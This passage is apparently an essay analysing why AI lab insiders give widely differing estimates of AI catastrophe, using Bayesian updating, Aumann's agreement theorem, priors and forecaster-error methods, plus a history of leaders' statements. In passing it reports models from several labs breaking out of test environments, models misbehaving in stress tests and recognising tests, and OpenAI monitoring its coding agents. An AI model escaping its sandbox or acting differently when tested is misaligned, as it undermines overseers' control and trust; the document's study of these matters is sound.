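| xAI | 0 | 0 | D- | No | No |

The number of papers a lab publishes gives a rough idea of how many people there are looking for problems, although published research is not itself private evidence. Anthropic has 46 publications, many of them on alignment or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and the researchers who worked on them also saw results that were never published. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so few people there may be in a position to notice the same things.

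Testing differs in a similar way. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, which included no data on whether its models can do AI research, an ability that matters a great deal to people who fear self-improving AI. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests for this ability, and two judged that OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. OpenAI also has an AI model read the full record of its internal coding agents' actions and reasoning and flag anything that may conflict with the user's intent or company rules. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan for such monitoring at xAI. If agents at both companies misbehaved equally often, OpenAI's staff would probably know more about it than xAI's.

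Meta is catching up. It published three pieces of safety research in the first five months of 2026, compared with one in all of 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the overall ranking, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The index is an imperfect guide to what insiders know. The Institute campaigns against the risks it grades companies on, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The Institute also relies mainly on public information and admits that it struggles to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. This is a particular problem with xAI, which did not answer its survey. But xAI seems unlikely to have a large undisclosed safety programme, since a company with good test results would have good reason to show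 them.

The labs' best unreleased models are harder to compare. METR has seen four labs' models and chose not to rank them. Released products offer some clues. In July 2026 xAI, by then also known as SpaceXAI, was about to launch a model built with the coding company Cursor. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) described it as aimed at Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic already had a model stronger than its Opus models, called Mythos. It had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, in virtually every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic's staff saw this before they told anyone else. Unless xAI had a much better model than the one it was about to sell, its staff had only read about such abilities.

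Each lab also has records of how people use its own products. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, explains that these records matter because testers' prompts can be unrepresentative and a model may recognise them as a test. OpenAI can study real conversations with ChatGPT, and xAI can study those with Grok, but neither can study the other's.

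Safety research may not be what makes some labs more alarmed than others. Anthropic has the most safety publications and has made some of the most alarming public statements, which fits the idea that research causes alarm. xAI doesn't fit, because Elon Musk's risk estimate is about as high as those from Anthropic, and he borrowed it from Geoffrey Hinton. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

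### Disagreement among colleagues

Comparing colleagues is a better way to test whether lab-specific evidence explains why insiders disagree. Two people at the same lab use the same internal models, can often read the same incident reports and hear the same rumours, so they share more evidence than two people at different labs do. If they still disagree about as much, differences between the labs' evidence can't be the main reason for the disagreement among insiders.

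Suppose three researchers at each of two labs estimate the chance of the same catastrophe by the same date. At one lab they say 1.2%, 10% and 50%, which are odds of 1 to 81, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. At the other they say 3.6%, 25% and 75%, or odds of 1 to 27, 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. The middle estimate at the second lab has three times the odds of the middle estimate at the first, and something the second lab has seen might explain that. But within each lab, the most worried person's odds are 81 times the least worried person's. If we measure variance in the logarithm of the odds, so that each tripling counts equally, the difference between the labs accounts for about 9% of the total variance among these six people, and disagreement among colleagues accounts for the other 91%.

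A large gap in views between labs wouldn't prove that they had different evidence, because people may choose a lab that already shares their views. But if there were little or no gap between labs, and people inside each lab disagreed widely, that would count strongly against the idea that each lab has its own evidence.

No lab seems to have published a survey of its own staff that would allow this calculation, so the only evidence is scattered remarks. At Anthropic, the cofounder Chris Olah wrote in the company's early years that some colleagues were very pessimistic and others optimistic, and that they often debated the question. He thought there was not yet any real empirical evidence on it. More recently, Samuel Marks said that senior employees are more concerned, which implies that their junior colleagues are less so. He added that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow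 down", according to The Washington Times (2026), but didn't say what the others want.

The differences inside OpenAI look at least as wide. Jason Wolfe thinks humanity would be "quite lucky" to come through at the current pace, while Sam Altman says the company has never run a 10% risk of killing everyone. A few years ago, an outside tally listed Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher there, as giving a 65% probability of doom. Another OpenAI researcher has written that the company roughly doubled in size every year, and that recruits from Google and Amazon brought their old employers' cultures with them. The same researcher thought most people in AI, as in other industries, have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading. If that is right, many insiders have never used their access to estimate the risk.

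Google DeepMind's alignment team has published its members' opinions on a list of arguments that advanced AI would ruin humanity, and those opinions varied. Among the lab's better-known figures, Hassabis has been far more guarded than Alex Turner, who backed Coxon. At Meta, Yann LeCun dismissed such fears for years, yet senior Meta researchers signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development, as Nolan noted. LeCun had left by then, so he and the signatories may not have seen the same models.

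Coxon is the only one of these people to have publicly compared two labs from the inside. His complaint that OpenAI's staff, unlike Anthropic's, have not "internalized" the stakes suggests a real difference between the labs. But failing to internalize a fact usually means having heard it and not taken it to heart, and Coxon didn't say that Anthropic's staff had seen evidence that OpenAI's hadn't. He had also spent most of his three years at OpenAI and only a few months at Anthropic, where he may have spent more time with like-minded colleagues.

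This evidence is thin. It comes from perhaps a dozen people, most of them in safety teams or senior management, who spoke at different times and rarely about the same event. Still, it fairly consistently suggests that people within each of the three labs disagree widely. Evidence that only one lab has is therefore probably not the main reason people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree with one another. Such evidence could matter more in comparisons with xAI, but almost nothing is public about xAI's staff.

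### What a few people might know

The main weakness of the test is that colleagues don't all see the same evidence. Someone who works on pretraining may never read a safety team's incident reports, and a chief executive may hear about a bad result days before most of the company does. So some disagreement inside a lab could come from differences in evidence. Marks's remark about senior staff fits this explanation, as does Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in public. If three people at one lab had seen something decisive, their estimates would be high, but outsiders couldn't tell them apart from colleagues who had always been pessimistic.

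A lab would struggle to keep a discovery of that sort to itself for long. The labs build their models in broadly similar ways, so a behavior that appears in one model is likely to appear in another soon afterwards. In 2026, for example, models from several developers broke out of their test environments within months of one another. A lab could keep a decisive result private for longer if it came from a method that only that lab had developed, or from a model well ahead of the others.

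Outside testing would not necessarily reveal it either. METR had access for a few weeks in early 2026 and did not plan to repeat the exercise until late in the year. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its teams were already using its flagship model before outside safety tests had finished. It also said it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body if a model exceeded the level of risk the company considers unacceptable. Google DeepMind said it would aim to tell governments about a serious unmitigated risk where this would help safety. If a model at OpenAI had exceeded OpenAI's limit, researchers at Anthropic might have learned of it only if OpenAI told them or someone changed jobs.

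## What can a spread of estimates reveal about shared evidence?

The argument's second premise is that decisive shared evidence would bring insiders' estimates close together. That is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. People at all five labs could have seen something that multiplied each person's estimated odds of catastrophe by 100 and still have estimates as far apart as the published ones.

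### The parts of an estimate

In the example of the squealing brakes, the driver multiplied prior odds by a likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an insider's stated estimate becomes a sum:

log-odds = prior + shared evidence + lab-specific evidence + bias + noise

Each evidence term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so alarming evidence adds to the total and reassuring evidence subtracts from it. Shared evidence includes public knowledge and shared private knowledge. The lab-specific term covers only what a lab's own evidence adds to the shared evidence, so that the sum doesn't count any evidence twice. Bias covers incentive bias and any deliberate shading of the truth. Noise is whatever would make the same person give a different answer next week, such as the wording of the question or a habit of rounding to the nearest 10%.

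Now take two insiders from different labs, a worried one who says 25% and a calm one who says 1%. Subtracting the calm insider's sum from the worried one's gives:

difference in log-odds = difference in priors + difference in lab-specific evidence + difference in bias + difference in noise

The shared evidence cancels out because it is the same number in both sums. Any bias that affects everyone in the industry equally also cancels out. The gap between the two insiders, measured in odds, is therefore the same size whether their shared evidence is strong, weak or absent.

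The worried insider's odds, 1 to 3 (25%), are 33 times the calm one's, 1 to 99 (1%). If both have already seen shared evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, dividing by 100 shows that they must have started at 1 to 300 and 1 to 9,900. If they had instead started at 1 to 3 and 1 to 99, the same evidence would have moved them to 100 to 3 and 100 to 99.

| | Worried insider | Calm insider | Ratio of their odds |
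|---|---|---|---|
| Before evidence with a ratio of 100 | 0.33% | 0.01% | 33 |
| Stated today | 25% | 1% | 33 |
| After further evidence with a ratio of 100 | 97% | 50% | 33 |

An outsider who sees only the middle row cannot tell how the two insiders reached their estimates. They may have started in the top row and then seen something very alarming, or started in the bottom row and then seen something equally reassuring. They may also have held these views all along and learned nothing important. Percentages make this problem harder to notice, because the insiders are a third of a percentage point apart in the top row and 47 points apart in the bottom one, though they disagree by the same factor in both.

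The spread does rule out shared evidence as decisive as seeing the worn brake pads, which would have left both insiders close to 0% or both close to 100%. The lower the prior one finds believable, the stronger the shared evidence could have been. If the evidence multiplied the odds by 100, the calm insider must have started at about one in 10,000. If it multiplied them by 10,000, the calm insider must have started at about one in a million, which would have been remarkably confident about a technology that nobody had built.

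### Earlier estimates and similar outsiders

Comparing two people's estimates removes the evidence they share and leaves their priors. The effect of new evidence can be seen by comparing one person's estimates at two different times, which cancels the prior but leaves any change in bias and noise. Averaging these changes over many people at all five labs would reduce the effect of noise and of most lab-specific evidence, since one lab's bad news would tend to offset another's good news.

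The remaining change would still mix public and private evidence, so we also need to compare insiders with outsiders. Suppose that over four years the typical insider's estimate rose from 1% to 10%, while the typical estimate among outsiders who started with similar views and training rose from 1% to 5%. The insiders' odds rose 11-fold, from 1:99 to 1:9, and the outsiders' odds rose about 5.2-fold, from 1:99 to 1:19. Public news can account for the 5.2-fold rise. The insiders' extra factor of about 2.1 is the common shift, the best available measure of shared private knowledge.

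This measure is imperfect. A bias that everyone at the labs picks up, perhaps from spending all day with people who think AI is the most important thing in the world, would produce the same extra factor. Outsiders also listen to insiders, so if they raised their estimates because Hubinger gave his, some of the private evidence has already reached them and the calculation will understate that evidence. A fixed deadline can also hide a change of mind. Someone who said "10% by 2030" in 2023 and says it again in 2026 has become more worried about each remaining year.

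### Can honest people agree to disagree?

Insiders read one another's posts and argue with one another, though the discussion so far has treated each as working alone. Each person's estimate is therefore a clue to what that person has seen. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people's estimates must be equal if they have the same prior, update it correctly on what they learn, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people have common knowledge of their estimates if they tell each other their estimates and trust each other.

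The proof starts with every situation consistent with what the two people commonly know. In all of these situations the worried person's estimate is 25%, whatever evidence produced it, so the claim must be true in 25% of them, weighted by the shared prior. But the calm person's estimate is 1% in all of the same situations, so by the same reasoning the claim must be true in 1% of them, which is a contradiction.

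Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people who begin by thinking every bias equally likely each toss it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out how the other's toss landed, and both move to 1/2. Working out what the other saw is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from a single toss or from three heads in four. Similarly, an insider's estimate of 10% could be based on years of internal results or on an evening's thought.

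Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as another of his examples shows. Suppose an AI agent has malfunctioned for one of four equally likely reasons, numbered 1 to 4, and the fault is dangerous if the reason is 1 or 4. From her logs, Ann can tell only whether the reason is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. From his, Bob can tell only whether it is 4. The true reason is 1. Ann puts the chance of danger at 1/2, and Bob, who can rule out 4, puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but Bob does not know that Ann can work out his. As far as he can tell, the reason might be 3, in which case Ann would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

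If they announce their estimates in turn, this gap closes. Bob says 1/3, so both now know that the reason isn't 4. Ann says 1/2 again. Bob realises she would have said 0 if the reason were 3, so he rules it out and moves to 1/2 as well. Ann never changed her estimate, but she gave Bob useful information by repeating it after hearing his.

Two people with a common prior who keep exchanging estimates in this way always end in agreement, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever*. They constructed examples in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. They also found that the two may agree on a figure that their combined evidence doesn't support. Suppose two coins are tossed, each person sees a different one, and both estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, so neither has a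 reason to revise, although between them they know the answer. Five labs could be in a similar position, each holding a piece of evidence that means little without the others'. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that an exchange of estimates almost always leads straight to the answer that pooled evidence would give.

This matters for the labs because confidentiality agreements stop people from describing what they have seen but not from stating a probability. If insiders shared a prior and trusted one another, a researcher at Anthropic could convey how strongly a secret result affected their estimate by giving a number, and a colleague at OpenAI would have to take it into account. Evidence held by only one lab would then gradually stop contributing to the spread of estimates. Since people such as Hubinger and LeCun have known of each other's camps for years and still disagree, at least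 one of the theorem's conditions must fail.

Insiders lack common knowledge of each other's estimates because they give figures for different events and dates, and many give none. Some also distrust each other's judgment. When LeCun called Amodei "deluded", he was explaining why he would not treat Amodei's alarm as evidence. Geoffrey Hinton comes closest to what Aumann's theorem requires when he lowers his public figure to allow for the opinions of less worried people.

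Fixing these failures might still not bring agreement. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later results that need much weaker conditions than Aumann's. For example, people needn't be certain of each other's estimates, because the more confident they are of what those estimates are, the less the estimates can differ. A large group needs common knowledge only of who has the highest estimate. People can also be biased, provided each has a rational core that treats the rest of the mind's output as data, as a sensible chief executive might treat reports from unreliable staff.

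Cowen and Hanson also describe a test of whether two people share a prior and are using each other's estimates properly. If they are, neither should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own. Insiders fail this test badly; Hubinger, for example, could have been nearly sure that LeCun's next statement about extinction would express less worry than his own.

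### Why priors might differ

The common prior is the only condition essential to these later results. The economist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly about probabilities. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

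Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, allowed that "two reasonable individuals faced with the same evidence" might have different degrees of confidence in the same claim (quoted in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, 2015). In his theory, each person has their own utilities, which measure what they want, and their own probabilities. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists had accepted that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. He also used Aumann's theorem to argue against common priors. If people had common priors, they could not disagree publicly, but apparently rational people do so all the time, so a theory that assumes common priors will fail to explain important features of the world.

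According to Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, that argument needs more than Aumann's theorem, because Aumann's proof also relies on several unstated assumptions. These include that both people know which prior they share and that each knows the other updates on it in the standard way. Weakening any one of these assumptions allows people with the same prior to disagree even when their estimates are common knowledge. LeCun and Hubinger might therefore have started with the same prior and still disagree because each doubts how the other reasons. A long-running disagreement is good evidence that two people differ in something besides their information, but it doesn't prove that they have different priors.

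Different priors also make estimates harder to learn from. Sethi and Yildiz (2009), in *Public Disagreement*, modelled people with different priors and private information who keep communicating until everyone's beliefs are public. Listeners who don't know a speaker's prior have to guess how much of the stated belief comes from evidence. If the worried insider began at 25%, their estimate of 25% today reflects no net change from evidence. If they began at 0.33%, the same estimate means they have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100.

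Even if differing priors are reasonable in general, a particular pair of people may struggle to justify theirs. Hanson (2006) argued that people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Imagine one researcher who fears AI partly because of books they read at nineteen, and another who is calm partly because they spent their twenties working with robots that often failed. If both accept that they had these experiences for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI will be, neither has a good reason to prefer their own prior. To keep it, each has to believe that their own history was the better guide.

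Cowen and Hanson think most disagreement arises because people believe they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People who all assume they reason better will discount one another's estimates. Because people criticise this habit in others, Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest. They mean that people break standards they hold others to, usually through self-deception, not that they lie.

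This charge differs from the claim that lab leaders exaggerate their fears to attract investors. An insider could sincerely give a 25% estimate and still be dishonest in Cowen and Hanson's sense if they had never asked why equally informed colleagues say 1%. Cowen and Hanson's evidence is about people in general, and lab staff may be better or worse than average at considering why their colleagues disagree. But this kind of overconfidence could keep estimates far apart even if nobody had private evidence or a financial motive.

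Priors can also become too easy an explanation. Mailath and Samuelson (2019) point out in *Learning under Diverse World Views* that models that allow people any prior they like place virtually no limits on how their beliefs can differ, so someone can invent a pair of priors to account for whatever two insiders say. The explanation can be tested only with independent evidence of what the insiders thought earlier. For instance, if they agree on how to interpret the evidence and have pooled all of it, the ratio between their odds should be the same as it was at the start.

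### Would more evidence settle the matter?

People with different priors can come to agree given enough evidence. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who watch the same stream of data indefinitely will end up making the same predictions about what comes next, if neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible (QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out this condition). Someone who gives zero probability to AI being dangerous will never change their mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

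Suppose the two insiders at 25% and 1% see a series of independent pieces of alarming evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. After five pieces, their estimates are 91% and 24%. After ten they are 99.7% and 91%, and after fifteen both are above 99%. The gap grows from 24 points to 67 before shrinking to 9 and then almost to nothing. Published estimates can therefore move apart while the evidence is gradually convincing both sides, so a widening gap doesn't show that the evidence is weak.

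Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies when data keep coming and bear directly on the predictions. Nobody, including the insiders, has such data on superintelligence, and a catastrophe that ended humanity would happen only once.

People can also agree about the data but disagree about what they mean. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies people who are slightly unsure how to interpret the signals they see. In its basic example, the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch a long series of signals, each either a or b. In the usual model, everyone knows how often a appears in each state, so a long enough series reveals the state and everyone agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed instead that people have only a best guess about these frequencies and think almost any frequency is possible in either state.

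Suppose that researchers at several labs run a million stress tests, and that models misbehave in 30% of them. Everyone agrees on the 30%, and everyone expects about 30% in the next million. One researcher thinks that this rate is three times as probable if later models will be uncontrollable as it would be otherwise. Another thinks that the tests are so artificial that they would produce about 30% in either case. After all the tests are in:

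final odds = prior odds × (probability of seeing a 30% rate if later models are uncontrollable ÷ probability of seeing it if they are not)

The ratio in brackets is 3 for the researcher who takes the tests seriously and 1 for the other. More tests would measure the 30% more precisely but would barely change either ratio. There is a fixed limit to how much the evidence can change each person's odds, so their priors always matter. The shared evidence term in the sum of log-odds also differs from person to person, so it no longer cancels when we compare them.

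Acemoglu and colleagues showed that very little doubt is needed for this. For any version of the usual model, they could construct a slightly different one in which each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the two will end up with substantially different beliefs, because each expects the other to get it wrong. In such a model, the two can come close to agreement for a long time and then move apart as they start using finer details of the data. But agreement can survive if people consider surprising frequencies extremely improbable, as they would be under a normal distribution.

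An example from the same paper shows how finding more evidence can make people doubt what the evidence means. Radioactive residue at one site may suggest that a country has a secret nuclear weapons programme, and residue at three sites would probably look like proof. But if inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments or the local rocks. AI incidents could have the same effect. When models from several labs broke out of their test environments in 2026, a worried researcher could see a pattern of dangerous behaviour and a sceptic could conclude that the industry was bad at building test environments, though both would expect more incidents.

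### What forecasters' errors show about shared information

Research on financial analysts offers a partial solution to a similar problem. Analysts who forecast the same company's earnings use some information that they all have and some that each has alone. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) gives a method for estimating how much of the information is common.

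In this model, each analyst's forecast is a weighted average of the common information and a private signal, with more weight on whichever is more precise. Errors in the private signals make the analysts disagree, and averaging the forecasts tends to cancel them. An error in the common information affects every forecast, so it causes no disagreement and averaging does not remove it. The spread of forecasts therefore reflects only private errors, while the error of the average forecast reflects mostly common ones.

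With N forecasters, let D be the expected dispersion (the sample variance of their forecasts) and SE the expected squared error of the average forecast. The private errors that survive averaging contribute D/N to SE, so the common part is SE − D/N. Then:

common share = (SE − D/N) ÷ (SE − D/N + D)

Suppose five analysts forecast a company's earnings over many quarters. In a typical quarter their forecasts might be 98, 98, 100, 102 and 102 cents a share, which have a variance of 4. Over all the quarters, their average forecast has a mean squared error of 9.8. Private errors contribute the variance divided by the number of analysts, or 4/5 = 0.8, and common error contributes the remaining 9. The common share is the common error divided by the sum of the common error and the variance, which is 9/(9 + 4) = 9/13, or 0.69. If the analysts' private signals are equally precise, 69% of the precision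 of each analyst's information comes from what they all know.

The dispersion alone could not have given this answer. With the same dispersion of 4, the common share would have been zero if the squared error had been 0.8, and 0.9 if it had been 36.8. When analysts all miss in the same direction, and by more than they differ from one another, they were probably relying on the same thing.

Nobody can apply this formula to p(doom), because its dispersion and error are averages over many forecasts with known outcomes. Extinction can happen only once, and the world's survival so far doesn't prove that an insider who said 25% was wrong.

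The formula also cannot separate shared private knowledge from public knowledge. Barron and colleagues treat common information as public, but the mathematics requires only that every analyst have it. The figures would be the same whether five analysts had read the same press release or heard the same secret. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare insiders with outsiders on questions that have since been answered, such as how well a new model would do on a particular test. If insiders were consistently more accurate than similar outsiders, and their remaining errors tended to go in the same direction, they would probably be using information the public lacked.

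The method also assumes unbiased forecasts, but Barron and colleagues note that even analysts had tended to be optimistic, and that some copy other people's forecasts. Both problems have parallels at the labs. Elon Musk took his figure from Hinton, so counting the two figures as independent estimates would overstate how many people had looked at the evidence.

### What each explanation predicts

Research on forecasters suggests that comparing near and distant events is another way to tell priors from private information. Private information is usually most useful for the near future. Byard, cited by Barron and colleagues, found that it supplied 56% of the precision of analysts' information just before annual earnings announcements, up from 20% a year earlier. Patton and Timmermann (2010) found that economic forecasters disagree most about the distant future, where private information has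 little value, and that their differences persist. They concluded that these differences come from forecasters' priors or models rather than from differences in information.

If insiders' estimates differ mainly because each lab has its own evidence, insiders should disagree most about what AI will do next year, since having seen an unreleased model helps with that prediction. They should disagree more about what superintelligence would do if the main cause is different priors. The public dispute seems to be more about superintelligence, but insiders have seldom given the near-term probabilities needed for a proper comparison.

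The table shows what each explanation predicts for the spread (measured in odds), the common shift between insiders and similar outsiders, and how estimates change. Several explanations could be true at once. Strong shared evidence does not affect the spread if everyone interprets it the same way, so only the last two columns can reveal it.

| Explanation | Spread | Common shift | Change over time |
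|---|---|---|---|
| Different priors, weak shared evidence | Wide within every lab, and wider for distant events | Small | Insiders and outsiders respond alike to public news, and the gaps in odds between people persist |
| Strong shared private evidence | Could be wide or narrow | Large, in the same direction at every lab | Insiders at all labs move together, and outsiders follow if the evidence is published |
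| Lab-specific evidence | Wider between labs than within them | Differs from lab to lab | Estimates jump at one lab after its own discoveries, and labs converge if they pool evidence |
| Different readings of the same evidence | Wide, even after people pool what they know | Small, unless insiders share a reading | The same event moves people by different amounts, or in opposite directions |
| Selection | Labs differ on average if they attract different people | Can look large, but exists before people join | Individuals change little, while a lab's average changes as people come and go |
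| Incentive bias | Follows people's jobs and financial stakes | Depends on which way most insiders' interests point | Estimates change when someone's job or stake changes |
| Insincere statements | Differs between public and private estimates | Appears in public statements but not in private ones | Statements change with the audience while private beliefs stay put |

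## Did people hold these views before they saw the evidence?

If priors explain most of the disagreement, people at the labs should have disagreed in much the same way before there was much evidence. Before about 2020, no lab had a model that could hold a sensible conversation on any subject, so people's views on AI catastrophe in 2011 or 2015 were hardly influenced by the kind of test results and incident reports that insiders read today. Six well-known insiders left some record of their views from those years.

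### Early statements beside later ones

Shane Legg's views go back furthest. In 2011, the year after he cofounded DeepMind, an interviewer asked him how likely human extinction was as a result of badly done AI. He said it depended on the definitions, but for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

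Legg also gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In 2023 he told TIME that he had settled on that date more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and had not changed his mind since. He gave a 70% chance that he and others would know by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend. The problem could remain unsolved without anyone having built an AI that could kill everybody, so the other 30% is not a chance of extinction.

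Elon Musk was worried about AI nine years before he founded xAI. Answering a question at MIT in October 2014, he guessed that it was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described this as a warning "in no uncertain terms", though Musk had called it a guess. He was also ranking threats rather than estimating a probability. AI could be the biggest threat with a 1% chance of ending humanity, if everything else were less likely to end it. He gave a figure of 10% or 20% a decade later. In March 2024 it was for the end of humanity, and by October it was for AI that "goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*.

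Sam Altman was at least as alarmed in 2015, months before he cofounded OpenAI. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He expected the AI to want resources that humans were using, not to be malicious. He wrote that surviving it "may not be possible". His reasons were available to anybody. He recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and recalled learning as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in unpredicted ways.

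In June 2015, Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). Taken literally, that is a probability above 50%, though he sounded half-joking and gave no date. By 2026 he was insisting that OpenAI had never run a 10% risk of killing everyone by the end of the decade. These positions are harder to reconcile now that OpenAI expects to build such AI soon than they were in 2015, when he couldn't say whether it was ten years away or a hundred. Of the six, Altman is the most likely to have become calmer, or at least to have started sounding calmer.

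The early record for the other three is thinner. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it wasn't instructed not to. He and his coauthors set aside extreme scenarios involving superintelligence because they thought these could make the discussion too speculative. So the paper doesn't show whether he already held an estimate close to the 10% to 25% he gave in 2023. Demis Hassabis and his cofounders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. That suggests they were concerned about misuse or accidents, but it doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was.

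In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. They wrote that humans have that desire because they evolved, and that AI did not evolve. In a 2023 post cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), LeCun put his p(doom) below 1%.

| Person | Early statement | Later statement | Are the two comparable? |
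|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | 2023: 70% chance of solving alignment by 2028 | No. The first is about extinction and the second about a research problem |
| Elon Musk | 2014: probably the "biggest existential threat" | March 2024: 10% or 20% | Partly. Both concern the end of humanity, but the first is only a ranking |
| Sam Altman | 2015: "probably the greatest threat" | 2026: OpenAI has never run a 10% risk | Partly. Both concern extinction, but only the second has a deadline |
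| Dario Amodei | 2016: a paper on practical accidents | 2023: 10% to 25% | No. The paper leaves out catastrophe |
| Yann LeCun | 2019: AI has no built-in drive to dominate | 2023: below 1% | Largely. The first gives a reason for the second |
| Demis Hassabis | 2014: wanted an ethics board | 2025: above zero | No |

Legg, Musk and LeCun therefore each seem to have held much the same view throughout, and they disagreed with one another from the start. Their early remarks may be unrepresentative, because journalists and forum users look for old quotations that are dramatic or prophetic, and few people look for what an ordinary engineer at Google thought in 2014.

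A survey from May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, is better in this respect. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. This outcome covers much more than extinction, and the question set no deadline. The median answer was 30%, but one person said 2% and another said 96%, which is more than 1,000 times higher in odds. These people worked in the same small field and had read much of the same literature.

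The results also differed by employer. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a median of 70%, while those from OpenAI had a median of 26%. Bensinger didn't report how many respondents were from OpenAI, but it was at most 22 and probably far fewer, because that 22 includes people from three other organisations. Nobody gave DeepMind as their employer. OpenAI trained frontier models and MIRI didn't, so the respondents with more access to private evidence were less worried. The choice of whom to survey mattered a great deal. At about the same time, another team surveyed 75 researchers from a wider range of organisations, only one of whom named MIRI as an employer. Their median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, even though the definition included deliberate misuse.

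### What a stable view can show

It is tempting to conclude that someone whose view never changes is ignoring the evidence, but a person who saw the evidence coming has little reason to change. Suppose that two researchers agree that the chance of catastrophe is 22% if AI reaches human level by 2030 and 2% if it doesn't. The first thinks it is 90% likely to arrive by then, and the second thinks it is 10% likely. Their overall estimates are:

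first researcher: (90% × 22%) + (10% × 2%) = 20%

second researcher: (10% × 22%) + (90% × 2%) = 4%

AI then improves so quickly that both become certain it will arrive in time, and both now say 22%. Both have reacted correctly to the same news, but the first has moved by only two percentage points and looks stubborn, while the second has moved by 18 and looks open-minded or panicked.

Like the first researcher, Legg expected rapid progress, and it came roughly on his schedule. He may also have seen good and bad news that cancelled out. He told TIME that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties researchers once foresaw, such as getting AI to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not taken this into account. LeCun's views could have stayed stable for a similar reason. He has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and anyone who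 believes that has no reason to be frightened when they get better.

If Legg already took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously in 2011, nothing DeepMind saw later can have caused him to adopt that view, though private evidence might have kept him from abandoning it. Legg's book and Altman's reading of Bostrom are also examples of what Hanson had in mind when he asked why anyone should prefer the prior that their own history happened to give them.

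### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, were among the researchers who for many years dismissed Legg's predicted dates. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction," Legg told TIME. In 2023 both suddenly began predicting human-level AI within five to 20 years and said publicly that it frightened them.

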